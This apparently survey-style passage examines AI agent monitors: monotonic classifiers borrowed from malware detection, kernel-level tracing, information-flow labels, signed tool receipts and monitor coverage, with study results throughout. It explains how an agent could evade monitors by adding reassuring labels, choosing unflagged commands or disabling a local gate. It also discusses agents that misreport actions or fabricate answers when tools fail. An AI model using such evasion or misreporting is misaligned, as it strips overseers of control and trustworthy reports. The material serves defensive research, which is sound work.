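In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a monotonic detector on over one million programs from VirusTotal. It caught 62% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, about 13% less than a classifier with unrestricted features, a difference they call the "cost of security". The unrestricted classifier caught about 71% if the 13% is a relative loss, or about 75% if it is a loss in percentage points.

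Microsoft adopted the idea in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. Its monotonic models caught less malware overall than its ordinary ones, but they caught different files, so it ran both. Each month, one of the three monotonic models blocked malware that nothing else had caught, on an average of 200,000 devices. The monotonic models helped partly because they ignored digital signatures. The makers of LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in 2019, had signed it with a trusted certificate, which an ordinary model may count as a sign that a file is harmless.

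Running both kinds of model preserves the guarantee only if an alarm from the monotonic model is enough to block the file. Microsoft uses another trained model to combine the outputs of its models. If a low score from an ordinary model can outweigh a high score from the monotonic one, an attacker can again benefit from adding material.

In a detector that adds up weights, many faintly suspicious features can together push a harmless app over the threshold. Herzog and colleagues reduced this problem by changing how the detector combines evidence. Their detector, MalSets, converts each string in an app into 200 numbers and, for each of the 200 positions, keeps only the highest number from any string. It then multiplies each maximum by a weight that can't be negative and adds the results. Another string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score is monotonic. MalSets also needs no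 fixed list of strings, because it can convert any string into numbers.

The monotonic constraint lowered F1, a score that falls with both missed malware and false alarms. MalSets scored 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the constraint, a relative loss of 20%. For three other pairs of detectors, the relative losses were 23%, 37% and 65%. All these F1 scores are low partly because the detectors were trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from as late as 2024, with only 400 newly labelled apps a month for further training.

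No attack evaded any of the fully monotonic detectors. This was guaranteed because the attackers could only add material. The tests therefore confirm that the detectors work as designed, but provide no evidence about other kinds of attack. An attacker with full access evaded twelve of the ordinary detectors at least 95% of the time.

Whether the constraint is worthwhile depends on how much of the malware has been altered to evade detection. When the attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps entered the monthly retraining, the score of the unconstrained version of MalSets fell from 48.1 to 36.7. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker also kept the altered apps out of the group selected for labelling. With the constraint, MalSets stayed at 38.4 in both cases. An operator who expects few attempts at evasion would do better with the unconstrained version, at least on this measure.

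### Scoring a log while it grows

An agent's session is a growing list of actions, so it resembles the log of a running program more than a file. *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applied monotonic classification to such logs. The team, mostly from the antivirus company Kaspersky, used 2.9 million logs for training and 1.2 million for testing.

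They wanted to stop a malicious program while it was still running. An ordinary model that rescored the log after every new line could classify a program as malicious at one moment and harmless at the next. A program could also lower its suspicion score by doing something innocuous, such as starting a few processes from a standard folder. In the monotonic version, a new line can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

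This required making each step of the calculation monotonic. The detector looks for patterns that link types of event with the files or addresses involved. They redefined patterns so that new lines could create or extend them but never remove them. They also made the weights non-negative and, like Herzog and colleagues later, kept only the highest values across the patterns.

They compared the models by area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure that Sinha used for agent monitors. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On complete logs, the ordinary model scored 0.999998 and the best monotonic model 0.993811. The ordinary model therefore put about two pairs in a million in the wrong order, and the monotonic one about six in a thousand.

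The result reversed when the models had to judge programs as they ran. Each log received the highest score it had reached during the run. The monotonic models' results didn't change, because their scores are always highest at the end. The ordinary model fell to 0.511, barely better than guessing. Chistyakov and colleagues attribute the drop to the ordinary model's reliance on signs of harmlessness, which a harmless program may not yet have shown when it starts.

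The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary models, since the one tested had trained only on complete logs. Training it on partial logs would be difficult, though, because it isn't obvious how to label the first minutes of a malicious program that hasn't done anything harmful yet.

A monotonic score also shows when a program became suspicious. In one ransomware log, the score rose as the program encrypted more files, crossing the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program then would have saved the remaining files. But an agent could delete the family papers with a single command, so a monitor of agents would also have to score each action before it runs.

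In an agent's session, this approach would prevent a hundred routine commands from diluting the suspicion raised by a bad one. But it would also ignore real precautions. If the agent copied the family papers to a backup disk before deleting them, the copy couldn't lower the score, even though it would make the deletion much less harmful.

Long sessions are another difficulty, because once a harmless session's score crosses the threshold, it can't drop back below it. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless calls, the rate for both stages of Claude Code's classifier, and that its errors are independent. A harmless session of 200 checked calls would then have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm from a per-call monitor would interrupt the agent once, but a monotonic session score would stay above the threshold until someone reset it.

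### The features have to be monotonic too

The proof requires both that the model is monotonic and that the adversary's changes can only raise feature values. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) studies the second condition.

They start with a set $M$ of transformations available to an attacker. They write $P\preceq_M P'$ if the attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ using those transformations. A detector is robust against $M$ if, for every such pair,

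$$h(\varphi(P))\ge\tau\;\Longrightarrow\;h(\varphi(P'))\ge\tau$$

Their first proposition, proved above, is that the detector is robust if no transformation in $M$ can lower a feature and no rise in a feature can lower the score.

The second proposition is a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. The detector's own verdict can serve as the feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. If the detector is robust, an attacker can change the verdict from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so this feature can only rise. A designer who wants this kind of robustness therefore loses nothing in principle by looking for features that can only rise, though the proposition doesn't help anyone find a good detector.

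Many common features, such as proportions, don't meet this requirement, because adding text of one kind lowers the share of every other kind. The EMBER feature set contains several proportions. If a monitor used the share of an agent's commands that touch personal files, the agent could lower that share by running more routine commands, though this wouldn't lower the number of commands that touch personal files.

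Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features by hand. Some are signs of tampering, such as a missing signature. Others are quantities that are hard to reduce without the program's source code, such as how many sections the file has or how many functions it imports from other software. They trained six kinds of model on these features and on EMBER's several thousand, and then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had caught. The article defines robustness as the share of decisions that an attack evaded, but it reports 0% for a model against which every attack succeeded, so its results make sense only the other way round. The table below therefore gives robustness as the share of files that no attack got past the detector.

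| Model | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

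On EMBER's features, the monotonic models detected less malware than their ordinary counterparts. They were also no harder to evade, because the attacks could lower the values of some features.

On the 40 chosen features, no attack evaded the monotonic models, but none evaded the ordinary neural network either. The monotonic models also detected poorly. An AUC of 69.0% means that a malicious file scored lower than a harmless one in almost a third of comparisons. The random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, detected much better, and only 3 of the 200 files evaded it. Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best compromise.

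Most of the resistance to evasion in this test therefore came from choosing better features. But the attacks were standard tools limited to 60 seconds each, so an attacker with more time might evade the random forest more often. The monotonic models' guarantee would still hold, as long as the attacker couldn't lower any of the 40 features.

The researchers also tried selecting features automatically. They collected 1,033 altered files and discarded every EMBER feature whose value had decreased in any of them. A random forest on the remaining features beat the hand-picked set on both measures, with an AUC of 95.2% and no successful evasions. But the altered files probably came from the same tools as the test attacks, so the result may not hold against an attacker who uses different tools.

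Discarding features wastes information when an attacker can lower one feature only by raising another. Suppose a program can open a file with either of two equivalent system calls. Swapping one for the other lowers the first count and raises the second, so neither count is safe on its own, but their sum doesn't change. Gimenez and colleagues built a detector, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer, $L$, is linear, and training pushes it towards $L(\delta)\ge 0$ for every feature change $\delta$ that an attack can cause. A series of transformations then changes the layer's output by

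$$L(\varphi(P'))-L(\varphi(P))=\sum_i L(\delta_i)\;\ge\;0$$

and a monotonic classifier on top of it can't give a lower score. The guarantee requires a complete list of possible changes, which nobody has in practice, so the researchers describe ERDALT as empirically robust.

In tests that removed parts of ERDALT, the monotonic constraint improved robustness only when the linear layer beneath it produced suitable features. The plain neural network had a robustness of 82.0%. Adding only the constraint lowered this to 71.5%, adding only the linear layer raised it to 91.0%, and adding both raised it to 96.0%.

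An agent monitor could combine features in the same way. An agent can delete a folder with several different commands, so it can easily lower the count of one command by using another. Counting deletions by any method would make this harder, but it is difficult to recognise all the methods.

A model that is only partly monotonic can also fail. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed limiting neural networks to non-negative weights, including a version of MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes. Attackers could still evade that version by appending material to files. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traces the problem to the network's first step, which converts each byte into a list of numbers without preserving any order among byte values. Herzog and colleagues found the same weakness in an Android detector when they constrained only its last layer. Its F1 fell from 37.5 to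 17.5, and an attacker with full access still evaded it every time.

### When the adversary can remove evidence

A monotonic detector does not protect against an adversary who can remove incriminating features. Microsoft acknowledges this limit, and Herzog and colleagues call it an open problem to remove malicious features without breaking the malware.

Removal is easier for an agent because it writes its commands from scratch. The guarantee would prevent the agent from using a label or comment to get a command past a monitor that would otherwise flag it, but the agent could still write a different command that the monitor doesn't flag.

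Some features can't be removed, because the harm depends on them. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature *conserved* if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malicious function. The paper studies malicious PDF files, many of which contain a script. Deleting the tag that marks it as a script may be a tiny change to the file, but it can disable the attack. Adding a lot of meaningless content changes the file much more without affecting the attack.

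The monotonic guarantee would extend to removals if there were conserved features, which the attacker has to keep. Let $K$ be a set of such features, and let $x_K$ be the original vector with all other features set to zero. Whatever the attacker adds or removes, the new vector can't fall below $x_K$, so a monotonic detector will still flag the object if $h(x_K)\ge\tau$. In the monotonic version of the five-feature detector, a malicious program that can't work without A will always score at least 3, even if the attacker removes B. If the program needed only B, the attacker could remove A and lower the score to 2.

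Tong and colleagues instead used conserved features to improve retraining. Their main attack could insert, delete and swap parts of a PDF, and it ran each altered file in an isolated machine to check that it was still malicious. Retraining on edited feature vectors gave too little protection to two detectors that relied on a file's structure, but it became effective when the researchers kept the conserved features fixed in those vectors. For detectors that relied on a file's content, retraining worked without this step.

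The improved detectors also resisted attacks they hadn't trained on, including some that got around the conserved features. Detectors retrained on the main attack itself did badly against other attacks. *REPLICANT* found a similar weakness to additions left out of retraining.

Ordinary statistical methods didn't identify the conserved features. These methods select features that distinguish malicious files from harmless ones, but an attack may depend on a feature that many harmless files also contain. Tong and colleagues had to develop a separate algorithm to find the conserved features.

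The definition includes the words "on its own" because an attacker may be able to replace a conserved feature by changing several others at the same time. In the disk-space example, the command's name isn't conserved, because another program can delete the same folder, but the folder's disappearance is, because there is no deletion without it. However, folders also disappear in every legitimate clean-up, so a monitor that flagged this regardless of other evidence would block most of the work the user had asked for.

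### Guarantees for a limited number of changes

*Certified robustness* is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the verdict, whereas testing can only show that particular attacks failed. A monotonic detector with suitable features is certified against additions of any size. Other methods also cover removals, but only up to a limit.

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the tree structure of PDF files. One of their guarantees covers any insertion beneath a single main branch. On its own, the branch that holds the pages allows $2^{1195}$ combinations of features. During training, they calculated the worst score that any allowed change could produce and adjusted the model to improve that score.

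Averaged over three guarantees, 92.27% of the malicious test files would provably stay flagged. The detector classified 99.74% of unaltered files correctly and flagged 0.56% of the harmless ones. Good PDF detectors without such guarantees flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless files, so this one raised at least five times as many false alarms. It still raised far fewer than earlier detectors retrained on attacks, whose false-positive rates rose to 67% in one study and 85% in another. Attackers could still evade the detector with changes the guarantees didn't cover, but they needed up to 21 times as many changes as they did against detectors without guarantees.

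Another method, randomized smoothing, works with almost any classifier. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) classifies 50 randomly altered versions of a file's feature vector and takes a majority vote. Each version has some groups of features blanked out and noise added to others. If the majority is large, a small change to the original can't overturn it, and the larger the majority, the larger the change the certificate covers.

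Limits on the number of changes don't suit text that an agent writes. The agent can easily exceed almost any such limit by writing a longer explanation or adding another twenty comments, unless the monitor also restricts how much text it accepts.

### Applying the rule only to what the agent controls

A major drawback of the constraint is that no evidence of innocence can lower the score, even evidence the adversary couldn't have produced. The proof still works if the constraint covers only the features the adversary controls, so that the score can't fall when those features rise and the others stay the same.

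If C in the five-feature detector comes from a record the attacker can't alter, C can keep its weight of −2, and only D's weight has to go to 0. The harmless program with A and C then scores 1 again and passes. The attacker can still add D and E to the malicious sample, but adding D leaves its score at 5, and adding E raises it to 7.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, did this for detectors of Twitter spam accounts. For each feature, they decided whether increasing it could raise the score, lower it or do either, partly based on what it would cost a spammer to change. For instance, more followers could lower an account's score, because accounts with many followers are expensive to buy. With 6 of the 15 features constrained, a standard tree-based model caught 86.7% of spam accounts and wrongly flagged 2.7% of legitimate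 ones, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% without the constraints. This loss is much smaller than in the malware studies, though the task is also different.

For an agent monitor, the user's messages correspond to the features that may lower the score, and the agent's labels and comments to those that may not. The monitor could then clear the deletion of a particular folder because the user asked for it, but not because the agent described the folder as temporary.

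Chen and colleagues also trained models that limited the influence of easily changed features in both directions. Changing only one such feature can move the score by at most a constant $c$. An object that scores at least $\tau+c$ therefore stays flagged however the adversary changes that feature. The feature can still change the result in borderline cases, so the model keeps some of the information in it.

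A monitor that is itself a language model has no list of weights to constrain, and an added sentence can move its answer in either direction. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) made some layers of language models monotonic and found that the models became more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. It didn't constrain the layers that combine information from different parts of the text, so adding a reassuring sentence could still lower a monitor's suspicion.

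A designer can get that guarantee for a label without changing the model, by turning the earlier test, which runs the monitor with and without the agent's text, into a permanent rule. If the two scores are $h_{\text{with}}$ and $h_{\text{without}}$, the system can use

$$s=\max(h_{\text{with}},\;h_{\text{without}}-c)$$

With $c=0$, the label can raise suspicion but never lower it. A larger $c$ lets a reassuring label clear only borderline cases. Setting $c=0$ is stricter than withholding the label, because it also catches actions that look suspicious only because of their label. It doubles how often the monitor has to run, and it keeps every false alarm that the monitor raises without the label. If the agent's text includes comments in a script, the designer must also check that removing them doesn't change what the script does.

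Several recent designs for agents combine signals so that one can't cancel another. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for agents in finance, sets the risk of each step to the highest of several signals, such as a dangerous argument or a critical change without a prior check. *ElephantBroker* (2026) sets a minimum level of human oversight for each type of action, and its safety checks can raise that level but not lower it. In *AIRGuard* (2026), a risk estimate can lead to stricter treatment but can't permit an action that the task or policy doesn't cover. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) makes it a general principle that additional context from the rules governing an agent should never widen what the agent may do.

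If a monitor's score is the highest of several signals, raising one signal can never lower the score, but added text may still lower a signal. For example, a reassuring label can lower a language model's suspicion rating for the whole transcript. The score still can't fall below the highest of the other signals, so the protection is only as good as the best signal that the agent's text doesn't affect.

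These agent systems apply the principle through fixed rules. Nobody appears to have published a test of a trained monotonic classifier on AI agents' actions, in which an agent or attacker adds labels, comments or harmless steps to actions the monitor has already flagged. Error rates from malware detection can't substitute for such a test, because nobody has measured how often a harmless agent session contains every feature of a harmful one.

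## Can a monitor take its evidence from outside the agent's reach?

Taking the highest of several signals stops an agent's text from cancelling an alarm, but some other signal has to raise the alarm first. The *reference monitor*, an old design in computer security, produces such signals by checking every attempt by a program to use a file or another resource.

Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A malicious user could write a program that took control of the operating system and bypassed its protections. Manufacturers had designed those protections to contain accidents, and Anderson's panel concluded that nobody could make such a system secure by adding controls afterwards. An agent with a shell has the same opportunity, because it can write and run programs,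 often on the same machine as its monitor.

### What the three requirements ask of an agent system

A reference monitor has to check every access, be safe from tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

To check every access an agent makes, a monitor must check more than tool calls. A call that runs a script is a single request to the harness, but the script may then open hundreds of files and contact other computers. Inspecting the agent's instructions beforehand cannot replace these checks. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) recorded 144 commands that an agent ran while following the documentation of 39 skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. Only 2 of the commands appeared word for word in the documentation, and 50 belonged to a class of action that none of the documentation's code samples contained.

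A monitor that does check everything can give a guarantee, which *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* proves. Let $L$ be the set of acceptable sequences of effects, where any beginning of an acceptable sequence is also acceptable. If the effects so far are $u$, the monitor releases the next effect $x$ only if

$$ux\in L$$

The empty sequence is acceptable. Blocking an effect leaves $u$ unchanged, and releasing one keeps the sequence in $L$, so no unacceptable sequence can occur. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the monitor, so a single unmonitored route invalidates it. It also assumes that the monitor handles effects one at a time and that a refusal stops the effect.

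A monitor is safe from tampering if the agent can't alter it, its settings or its records. Taneja and Weber's company, Pheo, makes a gate that checks an agent's commands before they run. They rate the gate against the three requirements and consider the tampering requirement only partly met. The gate signs its records, so later edits are detectable, but it runs on the agent's own machine and can't stop an agent with shell access from disabling it. Taneja and Weber count the requirement to check every action as met, although they acknowledge that an agent might reach a tool by a route the gate doesn't cover.

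A monitor that is a large language model is far too big to verify. The Pheo gate instead uses fixed rules, without a model, to sort each command into one of 33 classes in about 68 milliseconds. The same command always gets the same class within a release, so an auditor can reproduce any decision. But the rules classify a command by its text, which is an unreliable guide to its effect. Taneja and Weber don't claim that the gate can stop someone who knows the rules from writing commands that get around them.

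Anderson also warned against relying on teams hired to break into a system, because a team's failure leaves the system's security unknown. At the time, no known team had failed. The same caution applies to every monitor in this section that has survived a test attack.

### Operating-system records, before the effect is final

To delete a folder or contact another computer, a program has to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent can choose among many commands and describe each one as it likes, but if the command deletes a folder of family papers, the kernel receives requests to remove the paths of those files.

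King and colleagues found such records much better than transcripts at revealing some attacks. But the records come late, since an ordinary record of a deletion exists only after the files are gone.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running each command on a trial basis. Tether puts a temporary layer over the file system, so the command can read the real files but its changes go into the layer. A local proxy holds its network requests. Tether traces the command's system calls and translates them into a vocabulary of eleven actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload. A policy then permits or denies those actions. If it permits all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real disk. Otherwise, Tether discards the layer.

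In the disk-space example, the folder would disappear only from the temporary layer. The monitor would have a list of the deleted paths while the originals were still intact. It would not use the label "clear temporary files" in its decision. The same would be true if the deletion happened inside a script, where the command line reveals little.

System calls show which files a program opened, but not what it did with the contents in memory. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether therefore treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms. For instance, a search across a whole disk opens secret files, and Tether then blocks some of the agent's later actions even if the agent never uses what those files contain.

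### Labels that follow the data

Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and runs the same upload command again. Only the second upload leaks confidential data, so a monitor can't judge the command without knowing where the file's contents came from.

*Information-flow tracking* attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as the data moves. Let $\sigma(f)$ be the label of file $f$, on a scale from public to secret, and let $a\sqcup b$ be the stricter of two labels. Leaving aside a separate label for folders, combining files $f$ and $g$ into a file $d$ gives

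$$\sigma(d)=\sigma(f)\sqcup\sigma(g)$$

The agent's own working memory has a label too, $\mathcal{T}$. When the agent reads $f$, that label becomes $\mathcal{T}\sqcup\sigma(f)$, and whatever the agent writes afterwards is at least that strict. A rule can then permit an upload to an outside site only if

$$\mathcal{T}\sqcup\sigma(f)\;\text{ is public}$$

In the example, the report starts out public and the first upload passes. Copying the inventory into the report makes the report confidential, so the rule denies the second upload. Passing the inventory through several intermediate files makes no difference, because each copy keeps the label.

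A second scale can record how trusted the data is. Text from a web page gets an untrusted label, and once the agent has read it, the policy can deny actions such as gaining administrator rights. This works even if the monitor doesn't recognise an injected instruction.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. An open-source implementation of auto mode's classifier caught 91.6% of the same attacks and flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs.

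The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action, because the researchers excluded the rest. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much, so its false-alarm rate on unfamiliar work could be higher. Even with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, if one run in a thousand were an attack, only about one block in 48 would stop an attack.

They also had an AI agent try to get past Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it had found. Each fix had an identifiable cause, which is an advantage over rewording a language model's instructions without knowing whether the change will work. By Anderson's reasoning, though, the final 0% doesn't show that no gaps remain.

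Labels can also work inside the agent's own program instead of in the operating system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes two such designs. CaMeL isolates untrusted content from a trusted planner, which sets the tool calls based on the user's request before the agent opens any such content, such as an email. In some designs, a separate model then reads the email and only answers questions about it, so an injected instruction can corrupt an answer but can't add a tool call. FIDES labels content by both trust and confidentiality and checks the labels on each tool call against a policy.

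Dongol proves that a simpler measure makes an agent secure, whatever its plan. The measure is to permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted content. For example, an assistant that summarises emails could lose its ability to fetch web pages as soon as it opens an email. Dongol counts an agent as secure if every leak it has is also present in a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content.

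The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or the monitor's responses. It also assumes a plan fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an agent whose model chooses each call as it goes, as coding agents usually do. The measure also makes the agent less useful, because an assistant that has lost its sending tool can't reply to the email it has just read. A monitor that refuses every call would satisfy the definition, so Dongol notes that someone has to check separately whether the agent can still do its job.

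Labels and rules about past events are only as reliable as the records behind them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) blame the many false alarms in their replay test more on the recordings than on the generic rules. The recordings rarely included approvals, so a rule such as "delete only after approval" treated nearly every deletion as unapproved.

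Rules that used provenance, a record of where a value came from, were better at distinguishing attacks from harmless runs. But an attacker may be able to write text into those records. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it closed the gap the researchers tested, without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

An agent may also misreport what it has done. After deleting the family papers, it might say it had listed the folder first and found only temporary files. A monitor can check this if it has a record of which tools ran and what they returned.

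*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call. The harness, which runs the tool, issues the receipt. It records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few extracted facts, and short fingerprints of the input and output, then signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives. The model gets the tool's output and a receipt number, and has to cite that number when it makes a claim.

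A checker compares each claim with the receipt it cites. If the agent cites a listing that never took place, there is no receipt. If the agent says a search found nothing, but the receipt records three results, the claim is false. The check adds less than 15 milliseconds to a response.

Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed responses, two thirds of which contained a planted error. The checker caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 89.1% of misquoted facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did worse on inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and invented sources (78.4%), and it flagged 4% of the error-free responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but since the six kinds of error were equally common, it should equal the average of their rates, which is 87%. Real agents' mistakes may also be subtler than planted ones.

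Some of the checks depend on the model labeling its claims accurately. The system prompts the model to tag each claim with its source, to distinguish inferences from direct observations. The model writes these tags itself, and it would weaken the check if it tagged every inference as tool output. The system can detect a missing receipt or a wrong count without the tags.

A valid receipt proves that the harness recorded a call and its output, but not that the output was true. An inaccurate list that the agent had saved would also get a valid receipt. Anyone who can verify this kind of signature holds the key needed to produce it, so the receipts can convince the operator but not an outsider who distrusts the operator.

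The published format has a smaller weakness in its signature formula, which covers the fingerprints but not the result count or the extracted facts, although Basu says that altering the count would invalidate the signature. A careful checker would recompute the count and the facts from the stored output.

### Replacing an AI's judgement with a comparison

A monitor with a record of the tool outputs could ask another AI model whether the agent made up its answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tried this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* and found that the model couldn't tell. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

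The researchers built 30 tasks with real files and databases and made tools fail in nine ways, for example by denying access or returning only some of the data. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with these faults. Without a monitor, the agents answered correctly in 45.6% of the runs and gave an unsupported or wrong answer in 17.3%. In the rest, they admitted failure or gave no result.

The researchers replaced most of the AI judge's final check with ordinary code. The code extracts the main values from the agent's answer and looks for them in the recorded tool outputs. If none appears, the monitor flags the answer. For a sum, average or count, the code first recalculates the result from the retrieved rows, so that a correct total doesn't look invented just because no tool returned it. If an answer contains no checkable value, the monitor has the agent restate it. An AI model judges only whether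 the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked. A flagged answer goes back to the agent for one revision, so a mistaken flag does less harm.

Compared with no monitor, the new monitor raised correct answers to 56.3% and cut fabricated ones to 10.8%. Without the remaining AI check on the final answer, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Because the comparison is with no monitor, these results don't show how much the switch to code helped. The full monitor also includes a stronger AI model that supervises the agent's steps once an error has appeared, which accounts for most of the monitor's cost.

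Code is a good choice for this job because whether 48,750 appears in a query result is a simple question with a definite answer. A model asked if an answer "seems fabricated", by contrast, has to guess at facts it can't check. But the code misread some tasks that needed a converted total and rejected correct answers to them.

The code checks failed on incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. The agent had added up its rows correctly, so recalculating from the same rows would give 32,000 again. As in the disk-space example, this was an honest mistake, and the agent's claim agreed with its evidence because both were wrong in the same way. When tools returned partial data, agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with no monitor and 40.7% with the code checks. The full monitor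 reduced this only to 32.1%, partly because no error message appeared and so its supervisor never stepped in.

### Safety facts from the application

Some safety conditions concern events outside the agent's account, such as whether a manager approved a change. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* describes a runtime monitor that takes such facts only from the application, the ordinary software around the model.

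In one example, an agent repairs faults in a computer system. It may make a destructive repair only if someone has approved the repair and the system has saved a recent checkpoint. The application validates the approval and reports it to the monitor as a true-or-false value. The model can't satisfy the monitor's rule by writing "approved" in the arguments of a tool call, because none of the rule's inputs come from the model's text.

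A scripted test contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. One monitor checked the order of approvals, checkpoints and repairs, and another checked where reports were going and what they contained. Alone, each monitor let two unsafe requests through. Together, they blocked all six and none of the safe ones. The test shows the mechanism works on these cases, but it can't show how often a real agent would attempt something unsafe.

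The design depends on the application supplying correct facts. In one scripted case, the application wrongly classified a report as free of secrets, and the monitor that relied on that classification let the report pass. The other monitor caught the report only because it read the text.

Facts also have to be linked to the right task. In a related test, the agent could use the approval for one incident to send a report about another when the information linking approvals to incidents was removed. When the monitor instead lost access to the approval events, it blocked both legitimate reports.

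### Coverage or meaning

For all these kinds of evidence, the monitor's position in the system determines what it can check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 kinds of path by which an agent's decision can take effect, and works out which of them a monitor could check from each position.

| Position of the monitor | Paths it checks by design (of 15) | What it can read |
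|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of some tool servers | 1 | The full content of each tool request |
| Gateway that all tool servers go through | 3 | The full content of each tool request |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and which process acted |

A monitor in the kernel has by far the best coverage. Of its two remaining paths, one never reaches the kernel, and the other depends on how the operator has set up the system. But a kernel record shows only that some process opened a certain file, not which tool or session the process belonged to, and it mixes the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs. A monitor in the harness can connect a deletion with the tool call that requested it and with the conversation so far, but it checks only five of the paths.

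The figures are counts of path types, not of actions. If an agent does nearly all its work through one well-covered path, a monitor that checks five of 15 path types may still check almost everything the agent does on an ordinary day. The uncovered paths matter more if the agent chooses its path deliberately, because of an injected instruction or a misaligned model.

Adding more monitors helps only if they sit at different levels. Five of the 15 paths bypass every position above the kernel, so no combination of gateways and harness checks can observe them. A kernel monitor and a harness monitor complement each other, because the harness covers the path that never reaches the kernel. Someone then has to match the two records, which is difficult when the kernel's entries don't identify the tool call that caused them.

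Toyoda and colleagues also tested real products, using the guardscope software to replay 15 fixed actions and compare each product's log with an independent kernel record. The one kernel-level control they tested, ActPlane, checked 7 of the 15 actions. The actions belonged to only four of the 15 kinds of path, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 13 of 15 in the table. It does show that a kernel-level product covers only the events its developers have chosen to intercept, even if its position in the kernel would let it cover more. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the kernel versions the researchers tried.

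Most of the deployed systems surveyed are placed where they cover only a narrow range of an agent's actions. Gateways are the largest group. Kernel-level controls are rare, which is understandable because they have to run on the agent's own machine and their records are harder to interpret. A product that advertises control over an agent's actions may therefore check only those that pass through one channel.

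In these tests, "checked" means only that an action passed a point where the product could have stopped it. A product with a bad policy could check all 15 actions and allow every one.

### What the user wanted and what the policy should forbid

Even a complete and untampered record of the deletion wouldn't show whether the user wanted the family papers deleted. Tether therefore requires someone to state, for each task, which files and network addresses are protected or permitted. The researchers took these settings from detailed task descriptions, but a request like "Free some disk space" doesn't provide them. Tether could permit the deletion if nobody had marked the folder as protected. If the folder was marked, Tether might block the deletion even after the user had asked for it.

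Many of Tether's false alarms were disagreements of this kind. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected system file that the task didn't mention, often while installing software. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to object, and suggest it could ask the user instead of refusing. Some harm doesn't violate any rule about files or data flows. An agent could damage a program by making bad changes to a file it has permission to edit, and detecting that requires judging the content. This was true of 28.2% of the runs they analysed from one benchmark and 22.1% from the other.

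Dongol gives a case in which a security guarantee holds but the agent still does something its user didn't authorise. A user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction makes it send the calendar to someone who hasn't requested one. By Dongol's definition this isn't a new leak, because that person could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting.

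Formal proofs have the same limit. Tether's policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it, including that data labelled secret never enters the agent's working memory. The proof can't establish that somebody labelled the right files secret. Writing good policies is also slow. By their account, practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years.

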